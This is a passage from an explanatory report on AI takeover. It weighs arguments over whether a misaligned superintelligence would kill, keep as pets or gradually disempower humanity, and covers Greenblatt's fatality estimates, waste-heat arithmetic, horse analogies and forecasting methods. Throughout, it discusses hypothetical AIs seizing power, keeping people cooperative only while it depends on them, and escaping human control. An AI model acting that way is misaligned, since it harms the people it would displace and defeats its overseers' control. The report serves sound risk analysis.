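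Some opponents of the doomers infer that a superintelligence would have no reason to take such a tiny share. In 2024 Yudkowsky replied by comparing such an AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune was about $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Yudkowsky wrote that Arnault could easily give a stranger $77 but doesn't, and that an AI with no interest in people would likewise not give up even a tiny part of its income for them.

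Critics pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the comparison. He also has a good reason to refuse strangers, because giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have to spare only one inhabited planet. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and that his willingness matters much more than his wealth. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that the size of the Sun's output doesn't protect people from a machine that cares nothing about them.

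Christiano drew a different lesson from how few resources an AI would need to spare humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even a very slight preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the extra resources. He observed that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people would readily spend more than that on many things they barely care about, including respecting the wishes of gods they don't believe in.

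Sparing people could take even less energy if the AI didn't have to keep the whole planet as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growing their food would take much more, because crops convert only a small part of the light they receive into calories.

Christiano's argument is the better guide to what a powerful AI would do, because hardly any known agent is completely indifferent to everything outside its main goals. But the argument doesn't settle whether an AI's slight preferences would lead it to help or harm people, and Christiano wasn't especially reassured by it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more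 capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Why wouldn't it just go to space?

Space contains far more of almost everything than the Earth does, and machines don't need air, water or food to work there. People who find the atoms argument silly usually point to the asteroid belt as another source of material.

The asteroid belt holds little material, with a total mass only about 3% of the Moon's. The giant planets are much heavier than the Earth but consist largely of hydrogen and helium, and any rock they contain is deep inside. The Earth has just over half the mass of the four rocky planets. For a machine built on Earth, the largest convenient supply of metal and silicon would therefore be the Earth itself, although the machine could take a vast amount from uninhabited places first. Energy is far more plentiful away from the Earth, because nearly all the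 Sun's light misses it.

Earth's resources are also closer than those in space. People know that asteroids contain metal, but they still mine in places like Australia because it is cheaper. An AI would probably find space travel much easier than people do, but it would also find mining on Earth easier. And it could expand into space and still use Earth's resources, just as a company can open a factory abroad and keep the one at home.

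Sparing the Earth would therefore mainly delay an AI's expansion. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He thought that people at MIRI, who expect much faster progress, should put it at hours or days. A single AI in charge of everything could easily accept that. An AI competing with others might not, because a rival that moved a few days sooner could end up with a much larger share of the total resources. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

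Competition between AIs might deter each of them from attempting a takeover. But if people did lose control, the same competition could leave every AI unable to spare the resources people need to survive.

### How much industry could the planet stand?

Christiano also thought pollution and other by-products of rapid industrial growth were much more likely than a Dyson sphere to ruin the Earth for people. The simplest by-product to calculate is heat, because almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat. The calculation below is this report's own and uses round figures.

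People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. To keep a steady temperature, the planet must radiate all the heat it receives back into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Its average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. If energy use doubles *n* times and nothing else changes, the new temperature in kelvins is roughly

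*T* = 288 × (1 + 2<sup>*n*</sup> / 6,000)<sup>1/4</sup>

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | almost none | 15°C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 3°C | 18°C |
| 9 | 10,200 | 6°C | 21°C |
| 10 | 20,500 | 12°C | 27°C |
| 11 | 41,000 | 22°C | 37°C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 40°C | 55°C |

After 11 doublings, the planet's average temperature would match that of the human body. Most places would be deadly, though people might survive for a while near the poles or high in the mountains. Another doubling would make nearly the entire surface uninhabitable. The real limit would probably come one or two doublings sooner, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat.

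How soon this would happen depends on the rate of growth. At 2% growth a year, energy use would double about every 35 years, so 11 doublings would take nearly four centuries. They would take only 11 years if machines that built other machines doubled energy use every year. With three years left, waste heat would have warmed the planet by only about 3°C, so the temperature would give little warning of how close the limit was.

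Nobody knows whether industry could grow that fast. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, quoted in Popular Science, objects to the idea of runaway improvement because an AI that designs a faster chip still has to manufacture it. Chip factories need a lot of energy, materials from all over the world, and carefully controlled buildings, all of which take time to assemble. More efficient machines could also do more work without using more energy, and an AI might stop expanding before it reached the limit.

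The figures in the table are for extra energy from sources that add heat to the planet, such as nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Ordinary solar panels mostly use light that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. Panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight they received into electricity would have to cover roughly all the land on Earth to provide eight doublings, so people would run out of farmland long before they overheated.

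The calculation also assumes that the machines stay on Earth and do nothing to cool it. They could reflect sunlight back into space, but they would have to block about a third of it to cancel out the heat from 11 doublings, which would be terrible for crops. They could also move their factories into orbit, where the waste heat would not reach the ground. An AI with cheap rockets might do this for its own convenience. The danger is greatest if industry grows much faster than the capacity to move it off the planet.

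### Could people earn their keep by trading?

Some people expect an AI to leave humans alone because it would profit from trading with them. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Economists usually credit the principle to David Ricardo, who published it in 1817.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 programs or grow 50 crates of vegetables, while a person can write one program or grow five crates. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up two programs for every crate it grows, while the person gives up only a fifth of a program. If they trade one program for one crate, the machine can get 50 crates by writing 50 programs, which takes half an hour instead of the hour it would need to grow them. In an hour, the person can grow five crates and trade them for five programs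 instead of writing one.

Both gain, but the person may still starve. The machine could grow five crates itself in six minutes, so it will never pay more for an hour of the person's work than the value of six minutes of its own time. If machine time costs a dollar an hour, the person can earn at most ten cents. The principle shows that a person does better by trading than by producing everything alone, but ten cents may not buy an hour's worth of food and shelter, and food could become more expensive as machines bid for the land.

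Yudkowsky points out that the textbook argument assumes everyone goes on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. Soares makes the same comparison in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The horse population fell dramatically, and he writes that the remaining horses are there because people enjoy having them around. He adds that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it didn't have to pay.

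Critics reply that low wages would not make killing people profitable. People would fight back, so an AI that wanted their land would have to weigh what it would lose in a war against the price of buying or renting the land. Other AIs might also object if they relied on the same property laws. This argument is reasonable for machines only somewhat stronger than people, but it weakens as the machines' advantage grows, because they would lose very little in a war they were certain to win quickly.

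The comparison with horses has a weakness too. Unlike horses, people own land, companies and the data centers themselves. Someone with even a small share of a vastly larger economy could live very well without working, as many retired people live on their savings. But that income would last only as long as the machines, or whoever controlled them, honored human property rights.

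## Would machines keep people as pets, or rule over them?

An AI that had taken control of the world might keep people alive because it liked having them around, as people like having dogs, or because it needed them for a while as workers. It might also gain control without a fight, because people had handed over the running of their economies and governments one task at a time. Any of these would leave humanity alive but permanently disempowered.

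### Minsky's remark about pets

The usual image of machines sparing people is that they keep us as pets, and it comes from *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach imagined a computer that ran a country's economy or nuclear defenses and came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He then quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, who supposedly told him that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". The quotation ends, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

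Minsky may never have said this. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found many reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following the robot down a corridor, but one of its builders said the team was changing computers throughout his visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky wrote a long denial of quotations in the article. In an interview published in 1997, he said one of them, a forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years, was "made up". Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the denial in 2016, so it isn't clear whether it covered the remark about pets.

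Whoever wrote that machines might keep people as pets meant it as a warning, but it later became a joke as well. In March 2015 Elon Musk said on a podcast that if a superintelligence began to improve itself rapidly, "We'll be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky." Sophos, a computer security company, reported that he may have been laughing by the end, though he had just given $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. The same month, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told an Australian newspaper that computers would eventually "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". He also said that wondering whether he would become a pet had made him decide to treat his own dog very well.

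By June, Wozniak was presenting the idea as a comforting one. He told a technology conference in Texas that machines smarter than people would want to look after them, and that being the family pet might be rather pleasant. Minsky and Musk had described becoming a pet as what would happen if people were lucky, whereas Wozniak now expected it.

### What happened to the horses

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this hope by comparing people to horses, as they also do when arguing against the idea that people could live by trading with an AI. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars replaced them. A fall that large among humans would be the worst event in history, and it happened to horses even though some farms still needed them and rich people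 still paid to ride them.

The horses that survived were useful or loved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be neither. They argue that a superintelligence could find a better use for people's atoms, and that one built in a rush would be unlikely to care about people even slightly.

They add that horses would have done even worse if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. This point is more worrying than the one about cars because it suggests that even an AI that liked something about people might prefer a substitute.

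The comparison with horses also has limits. Owners decided how many foals to breed, so the number of horses could fall sharply if owners simply didn't replace the old ones. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so to cause a similar fall, an AI would have to stop them or take what they need to live. Even an 80% fall in the human population would leave about 1.6 billion people. To argue for extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares have to add the claim that the AI wouldn't care about anyone at all.

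### How much would an AI have to care?

Paul Christiano disputes that addition. He thinks even a very weak concern for humanity would be enough, because sparing humanity would take so few resources. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that nobody understands the psychology of advanced AI well enough to rule such a concern out. He said that preferences form in messy ways and that most minds probably don't have simple ones. He could think of many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilization that created it, and he could see putting the chance that it would as low as 50%, but not 10%.

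Another commenter suggested that an AI might not need to be fond of humans to leave them alone, because a system trained on human culture could pick up a general respect for the boundaries of creatures that already exist. Such an AI would not seek to create humans if none existed. It would leave them alone because they were there first, and would do the same for a race of intelligent octopuses.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, takes a similar view, and its readers attacked it on a point that Christiano's argument shares. One wrote in the forum discussion that it is a fallacy to infer from someone caring slightly about something that they will spend a small share of their resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

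Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare humanity. If it sets aside a millionth of what it owns for the good of humans, it has a thousand galaxies for that purpose, far more than it needs. But an AI that puts each galaxy to the use it most prefers will spare people only if it prefers living humans to anything else it could do with a hundred billion stars. Both AIs could truthfully say that they would rather people lived than died, other things being equal.

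Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind of caring, and that people show it all the time. He wrote that even a fairly utilitarian person probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answered that people may behave this way because they are bad at grasping large numbers, a weakness a superintelligence might not share. One critic added that respect for the wishes of existing creatures is a very narrow target for training to hit. Greenblatt fairly pointed out that humans have some of this respect although nobody aimed for it, but humans are the only example anyone has.

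The slight-concern argument therefore undermines near-certainty that everyone would die, but it doesn't make survival likely. Soares claims less than the title of his book suggests. In the discussion with Christiano, he wrote that he did not confidently rule out a small future for humanity on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo. Such endings hardly mattered to him compared with the loss of the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies, so a warning of near-certain death should be meant literally.

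### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, on average about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be 25%. He described his notes as low-effort and very speculative, but he explained his reasoning in enough detail for others to dispute it.

He considered three ways that people might die.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of humanity dies | Chance that everyone dies |
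|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes the Earth unlivable | 25% | 15% |
| The AIs want people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't killed everyone | No separate figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die. Multiplying those two figures gives another 26%, for a total expected death toll of roughly half of all people.

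The largest entry, for industry, comes from the argument about slight concern. Greenblatt thought it 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gave a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to save them, for instance because the AIs were impatient or competing too fiercely to slow down. That leaves about a 70% chance that people survive the growth of industry (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He raised this to about 75% because some AIs might care a lot about people and others might not want rapid growth at all.

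Greenblatt's 85% depends heavily on an exotic idea called acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a bargain. For example, a distant civilization that cared about creatures like humans might do something the AI wants if it could predict that the AI would spare them. A small motive to spare humans could also come from the AI's own preferences or from a deal with someone else who wants humans to live, such as aliens the AI meets later.

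In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to keep humans alive at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at about 75%. If those were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But the 75% assumes that the AI takes such trades seriously and that nobody offers it more for a different outcome. If a reader doubts that distant strangers will trade for humanity's survival, the chance falls closer to 35%, and Greenblatt's reasoning then implies far more deaths. Soares wrote that one version of the trade idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

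In the same comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill most people to about 35%. One reader of the original post put the chance that AIs would have even a small motive, from any source, at no more than 10 to 15%. Someone else who replied estimated that about 89% of people would die after a takeover, partly because a misaligned AI might behave erratically rather than calmly weigh the cost of sparing people. These commenters accept most of the same considerations, and nobody has data showing whose estimates are more accurate.

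### Would an AI want subjects?

Human conquerors usually want someone to rule. Several commenters on Greenblatt's post argued that this is why many coups kill so few people, and that it is no reason to expect few deaths in an AI takeover, because an AI with robots would gain nothing from having subjects.

Greenblatt replied that some rulers live on mineral wealth and need very few of their citizens, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless too. A commenter answered that those rulers still need foreigners to buy the minerals, and that mass murder brings sanctions. This seems right, and it suggests that an AI, like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would have reasons to keep people alive and cooperative while it still depended on them. Greenblatt noted that killing fewer people could also help it keep human allies for a transitional period. Those reasons would disappear once machines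 could do all the work. Rule over a working population would therefore be temporary, and people's survival afterward would depend on whether the AI cared about them.

### What if the AI cares in the wrong way?

People love dogs, but they have bred some with faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe, and they routinely neuter their pets. An AI that was fond of humans might likewise alter them in ways it considered improvements, without their consent.

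Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He doesn't count this as survival, because he expects the AI to build an "optimized" copy of whatever it liked. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature but can't bear the suffering of wild animals, so they change nature until it suits them. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagined crude simulated people who constantly tell the AI what amazing work it is doing. Training a system on human approval could easily lead to something like this, since the simulations would approve of everything.

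Greenblatt counted people as dead if an AI changed them into someone very different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring every brain to approve of the AI. His estimates of deaths therefore include some outcomes in which many people's bodies are still alive.

Keeping the whole Earth as it is would take more resources than any other way of sparing people. An AI could use fewer by keeping people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, and Greenblatt thought that storing them as computer simulations of their brains might take only a trillionth of its resources. The less an AI cares about people, the more likely it is to choose the option that uses the fewest resources. If its motive for sparing them came from trade, the buyer's tastes would also matter. One commenter thought that a buyer might want humans in "a pretty nice zoo that is also optimized for some other stuff".

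### Is a kind master acceptable?

All these worries concern an AI that treats people badly or strangely. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that an AI would be a disaster even if it treated people exactly as they wished. He doesn't claim to know whether superintelligence is coming, but if it is, he thinks that trying to make it friendly is a distraction.

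He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which requires more than the familiar view that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Pettit's reason is that a slave whose master never interferes is still a slave. He defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests, as the other sees them. Domination depends on what the powerful party could do, so good behavior doesn't end it.

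Pets fit the definition. A dog may have the run of the house, but only because its owner allows it. Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would fail it even with a friendly superintelligence, because they would try to please the machine, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, in case it stopped being friendly.

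Stuart Russell has proposed machines that learn what people want and do it, somewhat like civil servants. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but thinks the proposal fails for a superintelligence, because people could not overrule it if it stopped doing what they wanted. He argues that even an AI guaranteed never to *want* to harm people would dominate them, as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only a machine designed so that it could not want to harm people would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, or that it would count as a real agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests could never be corrected as those interests changed.

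But the government of any large country already has enough police and soldiers to imprison or kill any citizen, and citizens of a working democracy don't usually think of themselves as pets. Pettit attributes this to their ability to contest what the government does in court, in public argument and at elections. Sparrow adds that, as a last resort, they can overthrow it.

This works better for citizens as a group than for any one of them. A large enough majority could always strip a minority of its rights, and no constitution can physically prevent that. If having that power counts as domination, every minority in every democracy is dominated, and Pettit's kind of freedom exists nowhere. If it doesn't count, because laws, habits and divided power make abuse difficult or unlikely, then a sufficiently reliable AI might not dominate people either. Sparrow's strictest claim, that even an AI guaranteed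 never to want to harm anyone would dominate people, is therefore hard to accept without condemning states as well.

His broader argument still holds despite the comparison. A government's power depends largely on the people who collect its taxes, staff its offices and carry its guns, and they can refuse. Several dictators have fallen when their soldiers would not shoot. An AI with its own factories and robots would not need anyone's obedience, so its subjects could not limit its power by refusing. Sparrow adopts the assumption, from the literature on superintelligence, that people could not limit such a machine's power. His argument is weaker if they could, for instance because different groups of people controlled AIs of similar strength.

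Being a well-treated pet would still be far better than being dead. Sparrow concedes that people might have good reasons to accept life as pets in some circumstances, but he wants them to recognize it as a threat, not a benefit of getting AI right.

### Losing control without a fight

The 1970 *Life* article also contains a forecast that has received much less attention than the one about pets. Darrach reported that AI experts expected economic planners to "gradually delegate to computers nearly complete control" of the economy, and generals and diplomats to follow, because the machines would be faster and cheaper. He also quoted Minsky as saying that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. If the quotation is genuine, Minsky saw early that people could lose control of a machine simply by coming to depend on it.

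Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power or even trying to. Greenblatt's estimates leave this possibility out, since he didn't count power that AIs gain through deals with people if the AIs largely honor those deals.

Kulveit and his colleagues give two reasons why large institutions serve people. The first is that people control them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions can't function without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. AI that can do human work more cheaply would remove the second reason, and Kulveit's group argues that the first would then weaken too.

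Much of what the economy produces is for people, because companies need workers and workers spend their wages. If machines did nearly all the work, wages would shrink to a small part of total income. More and more production would then serve whoever was still spending, which might mean companies run by AI buying chips and electricity from one another.

States depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A government that taxed AI companies instead, and whose police and army were machines, would lose little if its citizens went on strike or refused to fight. Many governments funded mainly by oil have had the money to ignore or buy off the public, which gives some idea of the effect.

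Culture has always spread through people, so a belief or custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and watched, and became many people's closest companions, ideas could spread because they suited the machines or the companies that ran them, whether or not they were good for the people who held them.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies with most of the money can influence laws and what people hear, and a public that has come to trust AI more than human politicians may see no reason to object. Competition adds pressure, because a firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human commanders may fear losing a war. Everyone involved could therefore have a good reason to give AI more control, even if they all dislike the result.

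The strongest reason to doubt this argument is that people would have excellent advice. If AI systems did what their users wanted, anyone could ask one whether humanity was losing control and how to prevent it. Billions of people would share an interest in acting on the answer, and for a long time they would have the votes to do it. Climate change shows that people do respond to a shared danger, but that they can understand it for decades and still respond slowly, because each country gains by leaving the effort to others. The argument is most convincing if change comes too fast for governments to keep up, and much weaker if it takes fifty years.

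People might also keep their influence without working. Pensioners are among the best-served groups in most rich democracies, partly because they vote. Norway struck oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it had the money. So groups can stop depending on work, and governments on taxing it, without disaster. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, and pensioners live among younger people who love them and expect to grow old themselves. There has never been a society that needed none of its people, so nobody knows what would happen to their rights in one.

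A further objection is that some humans would remain in charge, namely the owners of the AI companies or the rulers they supported. That would be an oligarchy, which could be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in control. Kulveit and his colleagues can answer that competition would press the owners to delegate their decisions too, until they had no more control than anyone else. This is plausible for a company with strong rivals, but a single ruler who had beaten all competitors would not face that pressure.

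Even a severe loss of influence might be reversible. People have taken power back from kings, churches and armies, but they usually did so by withholding their labor or threatening violence, and machines that could work and fight would make both less effective. Disempowerment would therefore probably become permanent once machines could run and defend the economy without people. Before that, people could still recover control, though doing so might cause great hardship, as in the comparison with the food supply that Minsky supposedly made.

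The danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The four-step argument for doom requires alignment to fail, so proof that companies can reliably give AI the goals they intend would answer Yudkowsky and Soares, but not Kulveit and his colleagues. The two dangers can also combine, because a misaligned AI would find it much easier to take over a world that had already put machines in charge of its factories, banks and armies.

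## How do people reason about a catastrophe that no one has observed?

No machine has ever wiped out or permanently subdued humanity, so nobody can estimate the danger by counting past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. An estimate made after the first case would come too late to help prevent it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by having them tie a prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

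Because no one has observed an AI catastrophe, doomers and their critics deduce conclusions from premises, draw analogies, invent parables and scenarios, and sometimes borrow diagrams from safety engineering. Each method can establish something, but usually less than the people using it claim.

### Multiplying the premises

The four-step argument for doom is a valid deduction, so a critic who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. But the conclusion can't be more certain than the premises. The third step depends on how hard alignment is and on what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, and Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* found that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled either question.

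Giving each of the four steps a 50% chance makes the conclusion about 6% likely only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already come true:

*P*(all four) = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1 and 2) × *P*(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a forecaster leaves out these conditions and estimates how likely people are to build a superintelligence, one with long-term goals, one with unaligned long-term goals, and finally one that has such goals and kills everyone. If every answer is 50%, the chance of doom is 50%, because the last question already includes the others. Multiplying the answers would count the same doubt about superintelligence four times.

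A person who assumes the earlier steps have happened may also need to revise their estimates for the later ones. If a company has built an unaligned superintelligence, its tests probably missed the problem or its managers ignored the results. Such a company may also have weak defenses. If that raises the probability of the last step from 50% to 80%, the overall probability rises from about 6% to 10%.

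People can easily go wrong when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the chances of its stages. In August 2015 the American election analyst Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the fourth is better than even. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. He points out that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, since they seldom dare to give any stage a very high probability. Ten stages at 90% each give an overall chance of 35%, and 20 give 12%.

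People may also be very unsure of the figures they multiply. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several powers of ten. Suppose each of the four steps has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and a forecaster can't tell which. The average for each step is 50%, so the average for all four is about 6%. But the true risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, and 66% in one. Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thought it more likely than not that the true figure was below 3%.

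Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should still use the average, because the one bad combination accounts for about two-thirds of it. Bates's point explains why a person can reasonably say that the risk is probably tiny but still deserves a lot of money.

### Adding up the routes

A conclusion becomes less likely with each premise it requires and more likely with each separate route to it. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilizations that face several independent threats and assumes complete ignorance about what fraction of them survive each one. Before any evidence, a civilization's chance of surviving *N* threats is then 1/2<sup>*N*</sup>. For four threats that is 6%, the same figure that four premises gave for doom.

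When people estimate the risk by multiplying probabilities, the result depends on whether they assume several things must go wrong for people to die or several things must go right for them to live. It also depends on how they divide up the threats. Suppose someone with no evidence either way assigns a 50% chance of surviving each threat. Counting AI as one threat gives a 50% chance of survival, while counting attack, resource use and subjugation as three threats gives 12.5%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Ignorance alone is therefore a poor basis for such a calculation.

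Routes to disaster also share steps. If AI could kill everyone in three independent ways, each with a 6.25% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9375<sup>3</sup>, or about 18%. But all three ways might require that people build a superintelligence, that it has long-term goals, and that nobody has aligned it. If each of those steps has a 50% chance, the chance of reaching the end of them is 12.5%, and adding more ways to kill people can't raise the total above that. If each of the three ways then works half the time, the total is about 11%. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require alignment to fail, so it adds more to the chance of a permanent disaster than a fourth way of killing people would.

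An estimate of the risk from AI will be too low if it leaves out a way that catastrophe could happen. Critch and Tsimerman tried to avoid this in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by sorting the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone according to who intends it. States, other institutions, individuals or an AI could intend to kill, or nobody could. They observe that people must prevent all five for humanity to survive. This is true by definition, so it helps identify possible dangers but is not evidence that any of them is likely.

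Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) turn the problem around in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask anyone who expects humanity to survive to say how, and they consider four answers:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- people ban the research;
- powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

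A forecaster estimates the chance that each answer fails, assuming the previous ones have failed, and multiplies these chances together, as with the four premises.

This approach corrects a habit of assuming that survival needs no explanation. But it overestimates the risk if the list omits a survival story. For example, many AIs of similar strength might restrain one another, even if some of them had dangerous goals. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) uses the method to remind readers of the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. One cause can defeat several protections at once. A race between countries could prevent a ban and also leave too little time for alignment and monitoring.

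### Why does a detailed story feel more likely?

The probabilities of the events in a story multiply, like those of the premises in an argument, so a story can never be more probable than the general claim it illustrates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone. If it would use biological weapons in half of those cases, and would trigger the weapons with a chemical spray in a tenth of that half, the chance of the spray version is 0.5%.

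People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused a flood of that size. The typical estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood and 2.2% for a flood from any cause, although any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. The earthquake gave the students a cause they could picture, and they seem to have judged the probability by how coherent the story was.

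*AI 2027* and the Sable story also supply a cause for every event. A reader who thought software couldn't possibly hurt anyone in a bunker has learned something from them, and should probably raise their estimate of the risk above zero. The stories give much less reason for added worry to someone who already accepted the possibility, however gripping the details are.

Detail can also make a claim seem less likely than it is. Under the heading "Really? Really?", Pinker quotes the massacre in *AI 2027*, which is easy to ridicule because it is so specific. But showing that this exact ending is far-fetched does little to weaken the broader claim that machines might kill or subjugate humanity, just as ruling out a flood caused by a California earthquake doesn't rule out floods with other causes.

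Scenarios are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. Critch and Tsimerman tell their stories mainly to answer people who respond to the idea of an AI catastrophe with "But how?" *ASI existential risk* starts with a simple scenario about biological weapons and improves it in response to objections. The scenario is explicitly not meant to convince anyone, but to let readers see which objections it survives. Harford gives a business example, from a book by the strategist Kees van der Heijden, of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer, because they never seriously asked whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

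### Gorillas, conquerors and parables

Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people are more intelligent, and gorillas' survival now depends on what people do with their forests. The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can take control of another's future without hating it, and that physical strength doesn't prevent this.

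The comparison with gorillas is weak evidence of how likely AI is to kill or subjugate humanity. People design AI systems, test them before release and supply their electricity, whereas gorillas had no such control over people. People also evolved to need food and land, while an AI's needs depend on its training. The comparison doesn't clearly predict extinction either, since rangers and vets now protect the roughly 1,000 remaining mountain gorillas. Comparisons with conquest are also skewed, because people remember the conquests that succeeded. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs, but at Adwa in 1896 an Ethiopian army defeated Italian invaders and kept the country independent.

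Critics often compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal while societies adapted. But neither technology could make plans or copy itself to avoid being switched off, so this comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute, much as the gorilla analogy does.

Past warnings can also support either side. In his Guardian review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) quotes their examples of dangers that people minimized, including leaded petrol and Chornobyl. He answers with predictions of disaster that failed, from Malthus on population to the Y2K computer bug, and with Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Even these cases are hard to judge, because programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before it could do much harm. Shariatmadari also notes that a serial doom-monger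 can still be right.

Some researchers have tried to make analogy more systematic by using reference classes, groups of past events similar enough to suggest a probability. Freitas-Groff (2023) gathered several in *AI Reference Classes* and used each to estimate how likely humanity is to die out or AI is to capture humanity's resources. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no one can predict from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Reference classes at least make an analogy explicit, so others can see how much the estimate changes with a different class.

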